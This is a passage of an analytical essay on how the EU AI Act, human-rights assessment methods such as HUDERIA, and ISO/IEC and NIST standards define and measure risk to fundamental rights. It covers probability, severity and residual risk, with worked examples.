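Malgieri and Santos argue that judges already measure how serious an interference with a right is. A violation is a yes-or-no finding, but interferences differ by degree. In their example, staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life. Filming them there is worse, filming them in their living room through an open window is worse still, and filming them in the toilet is among the most serious interferences possible. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

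Malgieri and Santos suggest three kinds of evidence for organisations that have to make this judgment in advance. The first is the law itself, including how heavily it punishes a breach, how long the breach lasts and whether it can be reversed. The second is how serious the interference seems to the person, their group and society. The third is the practical effect on people's lives, such as lost money or well-being. An assessor rates each factor low, medium or high and then judges the case as a whole, because Malgieri and Santos reject a purely mathematical calculation. They also leave out the organisation's intentions, which affect the size of a fine but not how badly an interference harms the person.

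Ratings like these do not need a common unit. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, money works as a measure of damage to property but does not suit freedom of expression, and the Commission accepted that it could not put a monetary value on the AI Act's effects on rights. A court that lets data protection prevail over a company's business interest ranks the two without putting a monetary value on either. But ranks cannot be added up. Agreeing that filming a person at home is worse than filming a person in a crowd does not settle whether filming one person at home is worse than filming ten thousand people in crowds. Impact assessments often have to make this kind of choice.

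Courts sometimes award damages for an interference with a person's rights. *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises one such case, *Bindl v Commission*. In March 2022, a man living in Germany used a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a Commission website to register for an event. The link sent his IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to Facebook's owner in the United States. No Commission decision at the time recognised US data protection as adequate, and the Commission had arranged no other safeguard. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, awarded him €400.

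The complainant had argued that US intelligence services might get access to his data. The court counted his "position of some uncertainty" about what was happening to his data as damage in itself. A harm-based assessment would have multiplied the tiny chance of access by the damage it might do, and produced a figure close to zero. The court rejected his complaint about other transfers through Amazon's servers. One connection had gone to Munich, and the other had gone to the United States because he had made a technical adjustment so that he appeared to be there.

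*Bindl* shows that judges will award damages for an interference that causes no physical or financial loss. It is weaker evidence that they can measure such an interference, because the €400 awarded was exactly what the claimant had asked for. Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*, a law firm's note, describes an award by the same court in October 2025, after the EU's anti-fraud office included personal information about a scientist in a press release. That award was 125 times the first, which is consistent with courts grading interferences by seriousness. But damages compensate for a violation without making it lawful, so the Commission could not have legalized the transfer in *Bindl* by offering the claimant €400 beforehand.

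### Scale, scope and remedy

Human-rights assessment has its own measure of severity, based on three criteria that the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights made standard in 2011. Scale is how serious the effect is for the people who suffer it. Scope is mainly how many people it reaches. Remediability is how far those people can be restored to their previous position.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address everything at once should start with the most severe effects and those that delay would make impossible to remedy, and consider likelihood second. Suppose the hiring tool is almost certain to send 500 applicants their results a day late, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing one applicant's HIV status to their current employer. The expected number of cases is about 500 for the late results and 0.001 for the disclosure. The Guiding Principles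 would still put the disclosure first, because it could gravely damage that person's life and could not be undone. This order is meant to keep companies from neglecting a grave harm because it is rare or affects few people. It only determines what to work on first, and does not make every system with a remote chance of severe harm unacceptable.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adapted these measures to AI in a method called HUDERIA. Its governing ministers approved the method in February 2025 and a set of supporting checklists a year later. The method is voluntary and has no legal effect, but it can help countries that join the Council's treaty on AI. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four parts of the method, which users may reorder or leave out.

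Suppose a town council is considering a program that flags benefit claims for fraud checks. The council's team first looks for conditions that make harm more likely, such as a history of bias in earlier checks, poor training data or staff who do not know how to question the program's results. The team then lists the rights at stake and the people affected, and considers whether to go ahead at all. It has to compare the program with the council's existing checks, paying attention to marginal risk, the risk that AI would add. The council should drop the program if its risks outweigh its benefits or if its use is incompatible with human rights.

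If the council goes ahead, it may consult claimants, especially those with little power to influence the decision. The team then examines the scale, scope and reversibility of each possible effect in more detail. Scale differs between groups, because a wrongly stopped payment is more serious for someone without savings. Scope covers how many people the effects reach, what proportion of each group that is, and how long the effects last. The council can repay the money later, but it may not be able to undo an eviction. The final part is a plan to reduce the harm and give claimants a remedy, and the council has to review its work as circumstances change.

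HUDERIA covers good effects as well as bad ones, partly for reasons of fairness. A program that speeds up payments for only some claimants may discriminate even if it makes nobody worse off. ISO 31000 also counts gains, as upside risk, but it does so because they help the organisation.

Council of Europe guidance says that a team choosing what to deal with first should consider the relative probability and severity of the effects, so the method does not put severity above likelihood. Gasiola and colleagues cite an earlier HUDERIA text to support reading the AI Act as putting severity first, but the 2026 edition offers little support for that reading. Malgieri and Santos do start with severity, mainly because an assessor has to know what an interference is before estimating how likely it is. This is a reason to assess severity first, but it does not show that severity should count for more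 in the final decision.

### The AI Act's Article 27 assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, if they use a system for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list other than critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A town council that buys the hiring tool therefore needs an Article 27 assessment. An ordinary private firm that buys the same tool does not, though it would probably still need an assessment under the GDPR.

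Deployers must carry out the assessment before they first use the system, and update it when the facts change. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to those groups. They must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify the authority that supervises AI products, but they do not need its approval. Because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for listed uses, these duties will not apply until December 2027.

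Unlike Article 35 of the GDPR, Article 27 does not list necessity and proportionality among the required contents. A deployer could follow the list and describe every risk of harm without explaining why it needs the system. Where the GDPR also applies, the GDPR assessment fills this gap. The wording is also inconsistent. Malgieri and Santos note that the AI Act refers to "impact on fundamental rights" in some places and "risk of harm" in others, while the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, uses "negative effects" on the exercise of rights.

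Researchers have begun to turn these duties into scoring tools. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes one of them, FRIAct, which combines a questionnaire with a matrix that scores each right in the Charter for severity and probability. MediaLaws (2025) published a completed matrix for a system named LoanLens. Before deployment, the assessors rated the effect on human dignity 10 for intensity, the highest in the table, and 2 for effort of remediation. The resulting severity was 6, and with a likelihood of 1 the final score was 6%. The figures fit a rule in which severity is the average of intensity and effort, and the score is severity times likelihood.

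| Right | Intensity | Effort to remedy | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Freedom to conduct a business | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Family and professional life | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5% |
| Liberty and security | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4% |

The matrix makes the assessors' judgments visible, so others can challenge them. But averaging the scores lets an easy remedy offset much of a grave interference, the kind of trade-off that critics of "risk to a right" feared. Dignity and the freedom to conduct a business also get the same score, although a court would hardly treat them as interchangeable. If an interference touched the core of a right, a court would not give it less weight for being unlikely or easy to remedy.

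LoanLens demonstrates the form but does not test whether it works. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, a company blog post, mentions pilots of HUDERIA that were meant to inform the 2026 version. Such a pilot would be most useful if several teams assessed the same system separately. If one team scored the effect on dignity at 6% and another at 60%, the score would depend more on who did the assessment than on the system.

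## The AI Act joins product safety to fundamental rights, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk and required providers to manage risk, but did not define the word. The drafters seem to have had the harm-based definition in mind. Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a record of one politician's proposed changes, quotes the original test for adding a use to the high-risk list, which compared risks by their "severity and probability of occurrence". The proposal also used the product-safety terms "hazard" and "residual risk".

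### How Parliament added the definition

The Council of member states settled its position in December 2022 without defining risk. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Amendment 166 defined risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the ...".

The negotiators worked from a table, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which puts the three institutions' versions next to a draft agreement. In the edition of 24 November 2023, the definition of risk appears only in Parliament's column, and the draft agreement repeats it word for word. Article 3(2) of the published law has the same wording (SpringLex, *Article 3 Definitions*, 2024).

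Parliament probably added the definition of risk to make its new condition for high-risk status usable, though its amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, give no reasons. Under the Commission's proposal, every system on the list of sensitive uses was automatically high-risk. The Agence Europe news report *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems* describes a compromise text from January 2023 that tied high-risk status to a risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the version that Parliament adopted, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) explains, a listed system was high-risk only if it also posed a "significant risk". Providers could hardly apply that condition without knowing what a risk was. Gasiola and colleagues note that a 2019 EU regulation on product inspections has a similar definition, and Guide 51 has nearly the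 same one.

Amendment 167 also defined "significant risk", based on the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the effects, and on whether they could reach one person, many people or a particular group. The negotiators dropped this definition, so the Act defines "risk" but not "significant risk". However, the Act still uses the phrase to determine whether a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules.

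### A product-safety formula for rights

In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, the French law professor Ho-Dac (2023) calls the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights unprecedented in its family of EU product laws. Since the mid-1980s, these laws have set essential requirements, mostly on health and safety, and left the technical detail to standards. A 2008 reform strengthened the checks on products before and after sale. The Act has the same structure, and Ho-Dac suggests that its legal basis could explain why it also covers fundamental rights, since the EU relied on its powers to regulate the internal market and to protect personal data.

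The Act does not fully reconcile the two traditions. The 2021 proposal's test for adding uses to the high-risk list referred to a "risk of harm" to health and safety but a "risk of adverse impact" on fundamental rights. The definition of risk that Parliament added in 2023 mentions only harm. A provider could therefore argue that a camera system that stores people's faces but causes no injury or loss has an adverse impact without creating a "risk" as the Act defines it.

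That argument should fail, because the Act's stated purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from the harmful effects of AI. "Harm" therefore has to include interference with a right. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act this way, and point out that these rights include the rights to a fair trial and to good administration. Harm in this sense is much broader than harm as Guide 51 defines it.

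But under the wider meaning of harm, the probability can be 1, and the size of the risk then depends entirely on severity. Like the mower's cameras, a program that infers workers' emotions from their faces is certain to interfere with their privacy. An assessor who instead estimates the chance that a worker loses pay because of the program will get a lower probability, and may overlook the interference.

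Managing the risk of a use does not make it lawful. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that even the uses they list as examples must comply with other laws. A hiring tool with an excellent risk management file could still break discrimination law.

### Which systems the Act bans

Article 5 bans practices whose risk the legislators considered unacceptable. Some bans depend on an estimate of harm. For example, a system that exploits the vulnerabilities of elderly people is illegal if it distorts their behaviour in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. Other bans apply regardless of how likely further harm is. Employers, for instance, may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

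Political bargaining partly determined which systems the Act treats as "unacceptable" risk and which as "high" risk. Parliament wanted to ban systems that sort people by biometric traits, systems that identify people from recorded footage, emotion recognition in several settings, and some kinds of predictive policing. In November 2023 the Council's presidency, the member state leading the negotiations, proposed to accept narrow versions of some of these bans. It offered to treat the rest as high-risk "in the spirit of compromise", according to a note in the Council of the European Union's table. The note gives no new estimate of how likely or severe the harm would be. Multiplying probability by severity therefore may not reproduce the border between the two categories.

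### Which systems are high-risk

The legislators judged the probability and severity of harm in advance for whole classes of systems. Article 6 therefore does not require a new estimate for regulated products that need an outside safety check or for the uses listed in Annex III.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Under the draft, providers are responsible for classifying their own systems, supervised by national authorities, and the classification takes into account everything the provider publishes about the system's purpose. Suppose a company sells an office assistant "for any task", and its advertisement shows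 a manager using the assistant to rank job applicants. The assistant would still be high-risk even if the terms of service forbade using it for recruitment.

The exception in Article 6(3) grew out of Parliament's "significant risk" wording. In September 2023 the negotiators considered a text under which listed systems were high-risk unless, exceptionally, they posed no significant risk. Providers who claimed the exception would have to document their reasoning and register the system, and authorities could carry out random checks, according to a Council of the European Union note accompanying that month's table.

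The final article describes four kinds of system that may qualify:

- a system that performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by type
- one that improves work a person has already finished, such as polishing a letter
- one that detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human judgment unless a person properly reviews the result
- one that does preparatory work for a later assessment

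A system that builds profiles of individual people never qualifies.

These conditions describe what a system does, regardless of how often it causes harm. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, says that the draft guidelines interpret the four conditions narrowly, and that a provider cannot reach "low risk" simply by requiring a person to be involved. Under this interpretation, a hiring tool is still high-risk even if the firm has tested it and found a tiny error rate. To avoid that classification, the firm would have to show that the tool plays only a minor part in the decision.

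Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to the list if its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. The Commission has to consider, among other things, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they depend on the system's result, whether anyone could reverse that result, and the size and likelihood of the benefits. The criteria for harm resemble the scale, scope and remediability used in human-rights assessment more than the two-part formula in Article 3(2). Because the standard is comparative, the Commission has to judge how, for instance, an unfair exam grade compares with an unfair loan refusal, but it doesn't have to set an absolute level of risk.

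### Residual risk "judged to be acceptable"

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It then estimates those risks, adds measures against them, and updates its assessment with data from real use. The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing technical information.

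The order of measures follows Guide 51. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" before it relies on controls, information or training. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk or say who judges it. In practice the provider makes the judgment first, and a regulator or court may review it.

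The Council of the European Union's table shows that the negotiators discussed this sentence at some length. The Commission had written "judged acceptable". Parliament wanted the risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and wanted providers to tell their customers the reasons for the judgment. The draft agreement of September 2023 left out the duty to give reasons and moved the adverb, so that the risk had to be "reasonably acceptable". The final Act omits the adverb. Parliament had also wanted providers to weigh risk management measures against the potential benefits and intended goals of the system, but the negotiators dropped that clause too.

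One sentence in Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. But these thresholds apply to test results and do not set an acceptable level of risk. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might set a limit of 2% on the share of CVs the tool misreads. That limit does not show how many qualified people will lose a job offer because of the errors, or how many would be too many.

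### What the probability measures

Gasiola and colleagues published the most detailed analysis of Article 3(2) in August 2026. They argue that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable meanings, and that the choice of meaning can change how regulators treat a system.

The Act does not specify which event its probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues compare this with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that rain will fall at some point on four out of ten such days, or that it will fall for 40% of today. In the second case, somebody who stays outside all day will almost certainly get wet.

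Suppose a medical advice chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers in a year is 10,000,000 × 0.000001, or 10. If the conversations are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. A provider can truthfully report the probability of harm as one in a million or as near certainty, depending on whether it means harm in a single conversation or harm at any point in the year.

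The difference matters most for small harms that accumulate. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health very slightly. An assessor who considers one post at a time will find little harm, but a user may see hundreds in a day.

Even if everyone agrees on the event, its probability may be hard to measure. Some harms are too rare to appear in any test, and others, such as somebody using a model to create a biological weapon, may never have happened. Suppose the chatbot's provider runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no harmful answers. It can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because at a rate of 0.3% there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. At that rate, 10 million conversations would produce 30,000 harmful answers, yet a provider that equates probability with observed frequency would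 report a probability of zero.

An analyst who applies Bayes' theorem and starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely would estimate about 0.1% after 1,000 clean conversations. The same test therefore supports zero, 0.1% and "up to 0.3%", and Article 3(2) does not specify which to use.

Choosing zero also rewards providers for testing little. A provider that ran only ten test conversations and found no harmful answers could report zero, although the 95% upper limit would be about 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, it would need about 3 million conversations without a harmful answer. Using the upper limit therefore gives providers a reason to test more, which seems better for a safety law. The extra testing is expensive, as Gasiola and colleagues recognise, especially for small companies.

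### How to combine probability with severity

Severity is even harder to assess. Gasiola and colleagues mention that people value the same loss differently. For example, an owner may value a house above its market price out of attachment. They add that a system's effects may spread too far for anyone to trace them all. They recommend ranking harms by seriousness instead of pricing them, and suggest that Annex III already contains a rough ranking, because legislators listed the uses they considered serious enough to regulate.

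The Act requires a "combination" of probability and severity. The simplest combination is expected risk, the sum of each harm's probability times its severity, which can rank a very unlikely catastrophe below a frequent nuisance. Under what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach, a regulator instead screens systems by severity and estimates probability only for those above a threshold.

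In an invented example, System A schedules shifts and has a 0.2 probability of giving a worker an inconvenient week, with a severity of 5. System B directs ambulances and has a 0.0001 probability of sending one to the wrong town, with a severity of 5,000. One regulator treats a system as high-risk if its expected risk is above 0.8. Another first screens out every system with a severity below 1,000.

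| System | Probability | Severity | Expected risk | Above 0.8? | Passes severity screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shift scheduling | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| B, ambulance dispatch | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

The two regulators agree on every fact but select different systems. A regulator who first screened by probability, with a cutoff of 0.01 for example, would select A and never find out how bad B's failures could be.

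The choice of severity scale also affects the scores. If assessors rate severity from 1 to 10, and give A the lowest rating and B the highest, A scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and B scores 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001. A's score was twice B's and is now 200 times B's, although neither system has changed. Short rating scales are convenient for ranking harms, but multiplying the ratings by probabilities can give rare disasters almost no weight. This is another reason to look at severity separately.

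### Does the Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues believe that the Act implies a severity-first approach within a wider balancing of interests. In this balancing, the legislator first weighs the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose to determine the risk the system would pose without regulation. It then weighs how much a rule would reduce that risk against the burden on providers, users and regulators. Depending on the result, it bans the system, regulates it or leaves it alone.

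The Act's exceptions support this account. The Act bans emotion recognition at work for monitoring morale but not for medical or safety reasons. The technology and the interference may be the same in both cases, so the difference in legality must come from the purpose.

However, the balancing account goes too far as an interpretation of Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, neither of which includes benefits. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh a heart pump's benefits against its risks, but those benefits do not make an infection less likely. Article 7 of the AI Act similarly lists benefits separately from the extent of harm. A simpler interpretation is that the legislators balanced risks against benefits when deciding what to do about a risk, rather than making that balance part of the definition of risk.

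The evidence for putting severity first is mixed. Gasiola and colleagues point to the ban on police using live facial recognition in public places, which applies, with exceptions, whatever the probability of harm. They argue that a regulator relying on expected risk could not justify such a ban for a severe but very unlikely harm. But live facial recognition scans the face of everyone who walks past, so interference is likely and the expected risk would be high as well. The ban is therefore compatible with either approach. Where Article 5 mentions likelihood, as in the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, it requires both significant harm and a reasonable likelihood of it, and gives neither priority.

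They also argue that Article 6(3) is a second step that exempts listed systems that turn out to have a low probability of harm. The four conditions do not quite fit that description. A program that sorts files by type, for example, is exempt because it has little influence on the decision, which may reduce the severity of harm as well as its probability. If the Commission keeps its narrow interpretation, a provider that can show only a low probability of harm would not qualify.

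The drafting history offers some support that Gasiola and colleagues do not mention. The Council of the European Union originally wanted to exempt small companies' systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. The presidency gave up the exemption in September 2023, partly because the effect on people's rights "would not depend on the size of the company", according to a Council note. A small lender rejects fewer people than a large bank, so its total expected harm is lower, but the presidency was considering how badly a wrong decision affects each applicant. The Council had also wanted Article 9 to cover only the risks "most likely to occur", which would have put probability first, but the negotiators chose "reasonably foreseeable" risks instead.

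The legislators rejected a rule that put probability first, and at least once gave more weight to severity than to the number of people affected, but the Act contains no general rule that puts severity first. Putting severity first is better understood as a sensible proposal for how regulators should apply the Act. It would keep them from ignoring system B, but they would need another way to address system A, whose many small harms could add up.

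### Risk hacking

Providers have good reason to prefer a lower risk estimate, because high-risk systems are subject to expensive duties. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a company chooses whichever interpretation produces the answer it wants. The chatbot provider could report harm per conversation instead of per year, treat a test that found no harm as proof of zero risk, and then stop testing before any harm appeared. It could plausibly defend each of these choices without lying.

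They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations. The chatbot's file might have to state the rate per conversation, the expected number of harmful answers per year, and the upper limit that the test data allow. This would take little extra work once the tests were complete, and a regulator could see at once whether a reassuring figure depended on one convenient assumption.

The warning is based on incentives, not documented cases, which could hardly exist yet because the high-risk rules do not apply. It also seems more serious for some articles than for others. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose and the task it performs, so manipulating statistics would do little to change its classification. A provider would be more likely to call a hiring tool "preparatory" when it effectively chooses the new employee. The Commission insists on looking at all of a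 provider's materials, which is a reasonable defence against this. Article 9 is more vulnerable because the provider estimates the risk, chooses the test thresholds and is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How much risk is acceptable

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fill the gap. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, treats Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, on matters such as data quality and human oversight, remove some of the risk, and Article 9 makes the provider look for what is left and reduce it to an acceptable level. On this view, a provider cannot defend a residual risk merely by showing that it met the other requirements. This interpretation explains the article's purpose but does not define the acceptable level. Schuett was writing about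 the 2021 proposal and found its requirements fairly vague.

Schuett reports that Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour a cost–benefit approach. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, prefers the safety-regulation principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a provider to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefits. Teichmann also argues that a provider should not deploy a system if the risk remains unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures.

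These approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose retraining a hiring tool on better data would cost its maker €100,000 and prevent the tool from wrongly rejecting ten qualified applicants, each of whom would lose €5,000 in earnings. Retraining would save the applicants €50,000 in total. A plain cost–benefit test would not require it, because it costs twice what it saves. Teichmann's principle probably would, unless a cost of twice the saving counts as grossly disproportionate.

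Article 9 seems stricter than either. It requires providers to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible, and retraining is technically feasible whatever it costs. The negotiators also removed Parliament's clause on weighing measures against benefits, which counts against a cost–benefit interpretation. But they kept a reference to "an appropriate balance" in implementing measures, and they limited the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. A court could use either phrase to excuse a provider from an extravagant measure. Teichmann's principle is a plausible compromise between these provisions, although none of them contains the words "grossly disproportionate".

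The example also leaves out rights. The maker could not use the cost of retraining to justify unlawful discrimination. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or intrusion into privacy, and that balancing benefits against rights takes political and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis.

After the retraining, 30 qualified people will still lose their chance of a job. A principle about when to stop reducing a risk does not determine whether a provider may sell a system with that effect. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. A committee of engineers can reasonably set a limit for a brake's failure rate, but it has much less authority to decide how many people a machine may wrongly turn away from a job, and the Act provides no method for making that decision.

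## International AI standards adopt the management definition, 2023 to 2025

While the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, ISO and IEC were writing AI standards. Their joint subcommittee on AI published guidance on risk management in February 2023 and requirements for AI management systems that December. Both documents treat risk as an effect of uncertainty that can be good or bad. Companies could therefore buy a ready-made AI risk process before the Act's high-risk rules applied, but it was based on a different idea of risk than the Act's.

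### What the standards take from ISO 31000

The guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, is in effect an AI supplement to ISO 31000. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause, and many of its clauses contain only a single line applying the older guidance. The subcommittee added nothing about AI to three of the eight principles in ISO 31000. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), has the same text.

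The guidance also uses the definitions in ISO 31000, so AI can create risks for an organisation "with positive or negative consequences on objectives". The drafters knew that safety engineers use the word differently, so they added a note that international standards have "significantly different definitions" of risk and that this often confuses people. The note has no advice for a company that must follow both kinds of standard.

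The requirements are in ISO/IEC 42001, or ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). It shortens the definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty" because ISO's management-system standards share a common set of core terms. Without "on objectives", the definition might count a rejected applicant's lost job as a risk even if the employer had no objective concerning applicants, and a note in the standard describes the definition as allowing "a broad vision". But the organisation's aims still matter under other clauses, because it sets its own AI objectives and writes the criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

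CEN adopted the guidance as a European standard in February 2024 and the requirements in March 2026, without changing either text. Both now have the prefix "EN", which does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### What an organisation has to assess

Suppose the firm with the hiring tool follows both documents. Under ISO/IEC 23894, its board sets objectives and decides how much risk to take, and managers carry out the other steps. They should list every place where the firm develops or uses AI and identify the AI risks "to which they are exposed". They should consult people inside and outside the firm, who can help decide what counts as fair treatment or bias. They should also consider how the tool might affect privacy, employment, freedom of expression and human rights in general.

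If the tool replaces an older method, the firm can compare the two, including whether risk moves from one party to another. This is useful for a hiring tool, which might lower the firm's chance of hiring the wrong person by raising a good applicant's chance of rejection.

The guidance therefore covers harm to outsiders, but only as a recommendation. Its list of things to consider about a firm's internal situation includes fundamental rights as one of the "expectations" of stakeholders, under the heading of contractual relationships and commitments. A firm can decide that an expectation, unlike a legal right, is too expensive to meet.

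ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter, because an organisation must meet its requirements to get a certificate. The organisation must identify who has an interest in its use of AI, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address. It must assess and treat its AI risks, and separately assess and document the impacts of its AI systems on individuals and societies. It must also record which safeguards it considers necessary and justify leaving out any on the standard's list.

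Applicants might want a person to read every CV. The firm may record this wish and decide not to grant it. If a law gave applicants the right to a human decision, the firm would have less choice, because its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

### NIST combines the two traditions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework's definition of risk draws on both the safety and management traditions. It defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which is close to the safety formula. The next sentence, adapted from ISO 31000, allows the consequences to be positive, negative or both.

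The hiring tool has a 60% chance of saving the firm 50 units and a 10% chance of costing applicants 100 units in lost earnings. Taken literally, the definition gives a composite of 30 for the saving and 10 for the lost earnings, so the saving oddly counts as the larger risk. NIST avoids this reading by describing negative impacts separately, in terms of how bad and how likely the harm would be, and by using "negative risk" when it discusses what is unacceptable.

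The more useful part of the framework is its list of who and what can be harmed. Harm to people includes injury, lost economic opportunity, violations of civil liberties, discrimination against a group and damage to democratic participation. Harm to organisations includes lost money and reputation. Harm to ecosystems includes damage to the natural environment and to connected systems such as supply chains and global finance. An assessor who works through this list will consider harm to the rejected applicants even if the firm has no objective about them.

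NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. When severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, it advises developers to stop work safely until they can manage the problem. For anything less serious, a firm could record the applicants' loss in full and still buy the tool.

### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

In May 2025, ISO and IEC published more detailed guidance on AI's effects on people, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42005. ISO (2025) says it complements the two earlier standards and concentrates on "the societal and human impacts of AI". The assessment starts with the people a system could affect and covers benefits, harms, system failures and foreseeable misuse.

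The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) draws partly on safety engineering, adapting its definition of foreseeable misuse from Guide 51. It also recommends reassessing the system when its data, its users or the surrounding law changes, and mentions labour representatives as possible contributors. For the hiring tool, a works council might know which applicants the old process treated badly.

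The assessment can still end up serving the organisation's own priorities. According to the draft, an organisation can use the results in its "overall organizational risk assessment". If a firm finds in its impact assessment that 20 qualified people a year will lose a job because of the tool, it then decides what to do about them using criteria it wrote itself.

The organisation may also decide which systems to assess. If it limits full assessments to "high-risk" systems, the draft recommends that it document its definition of the term. A firm could reserve the label for AI that controls machinery, and the hiring tool would then not get a full assessment, even though recruitment is on the AI Act's high-risk list. A careful European firm would notice this, because the draft tells organisations to consider the law when they plan assessments. In a country without such a law, the firm's own definition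 might be the only one that applied.

### The Commission's objections

At a webinar in May 2024, the European Commission explained why the international standards did not fit the AI Act. In her slides, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), Commission official Tatjana Evas matched the Act's definition of risk with the one in Guide 51 and contrasted it with definitions based on the "effect of uncertainty". She also gave "injury or damage" as the usual meaning of harm in EU product law. She evidently did not mean to exclude interference with rights, because her next slide included fundamental rights among the things providers must protect.

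Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre then listed four problems with ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001: they defined risk differently, focused on organisations more than products, consisted largely of guidance, and left technical gaps. The complaint about guidance is fair for 23894 but less so for 42001, which contains many requirements. But those requirements govern how a company runs itself, so a company could meet all of them without showing that its hiring tool reaches any particular level of accuracy.

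A year earlier, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) had sounded more optimistic in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*. They found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of what the Act would require, and that planned European standards would fill many of the gaps.

The Joint Research Centre's October 2024 brief finds that international standards tend to protect organisations' objectives. It calls the differences between this and protecting individuals "fundamental", and describes risk management aimed at people's health, safety and rights as new in AI standardisation. It recommends standards for other EU product laws as a model, but accepts that a European quality management standard could refer to useful clauses in ISO/IEC 42001.

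European drafters could take a definition of risk that suited the law from product safety standards, but no earlier standard had applied it to fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had previously used harmonised standards, or the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules, to attest to compliance with such rights.

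The brief is right about the definitions, and its qualifier "tend to" is fair, because ISO/IEC 23894 mentions human rights and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment. Its evidence is experts' readings of the documents, which can't show whether companies using 42001 treat people worse in practice than companies using product safety standards. The wording was enough for the Commission's purpose, because a presumption of conformity is based on the text of a standard.

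### The 2025 standardisation request

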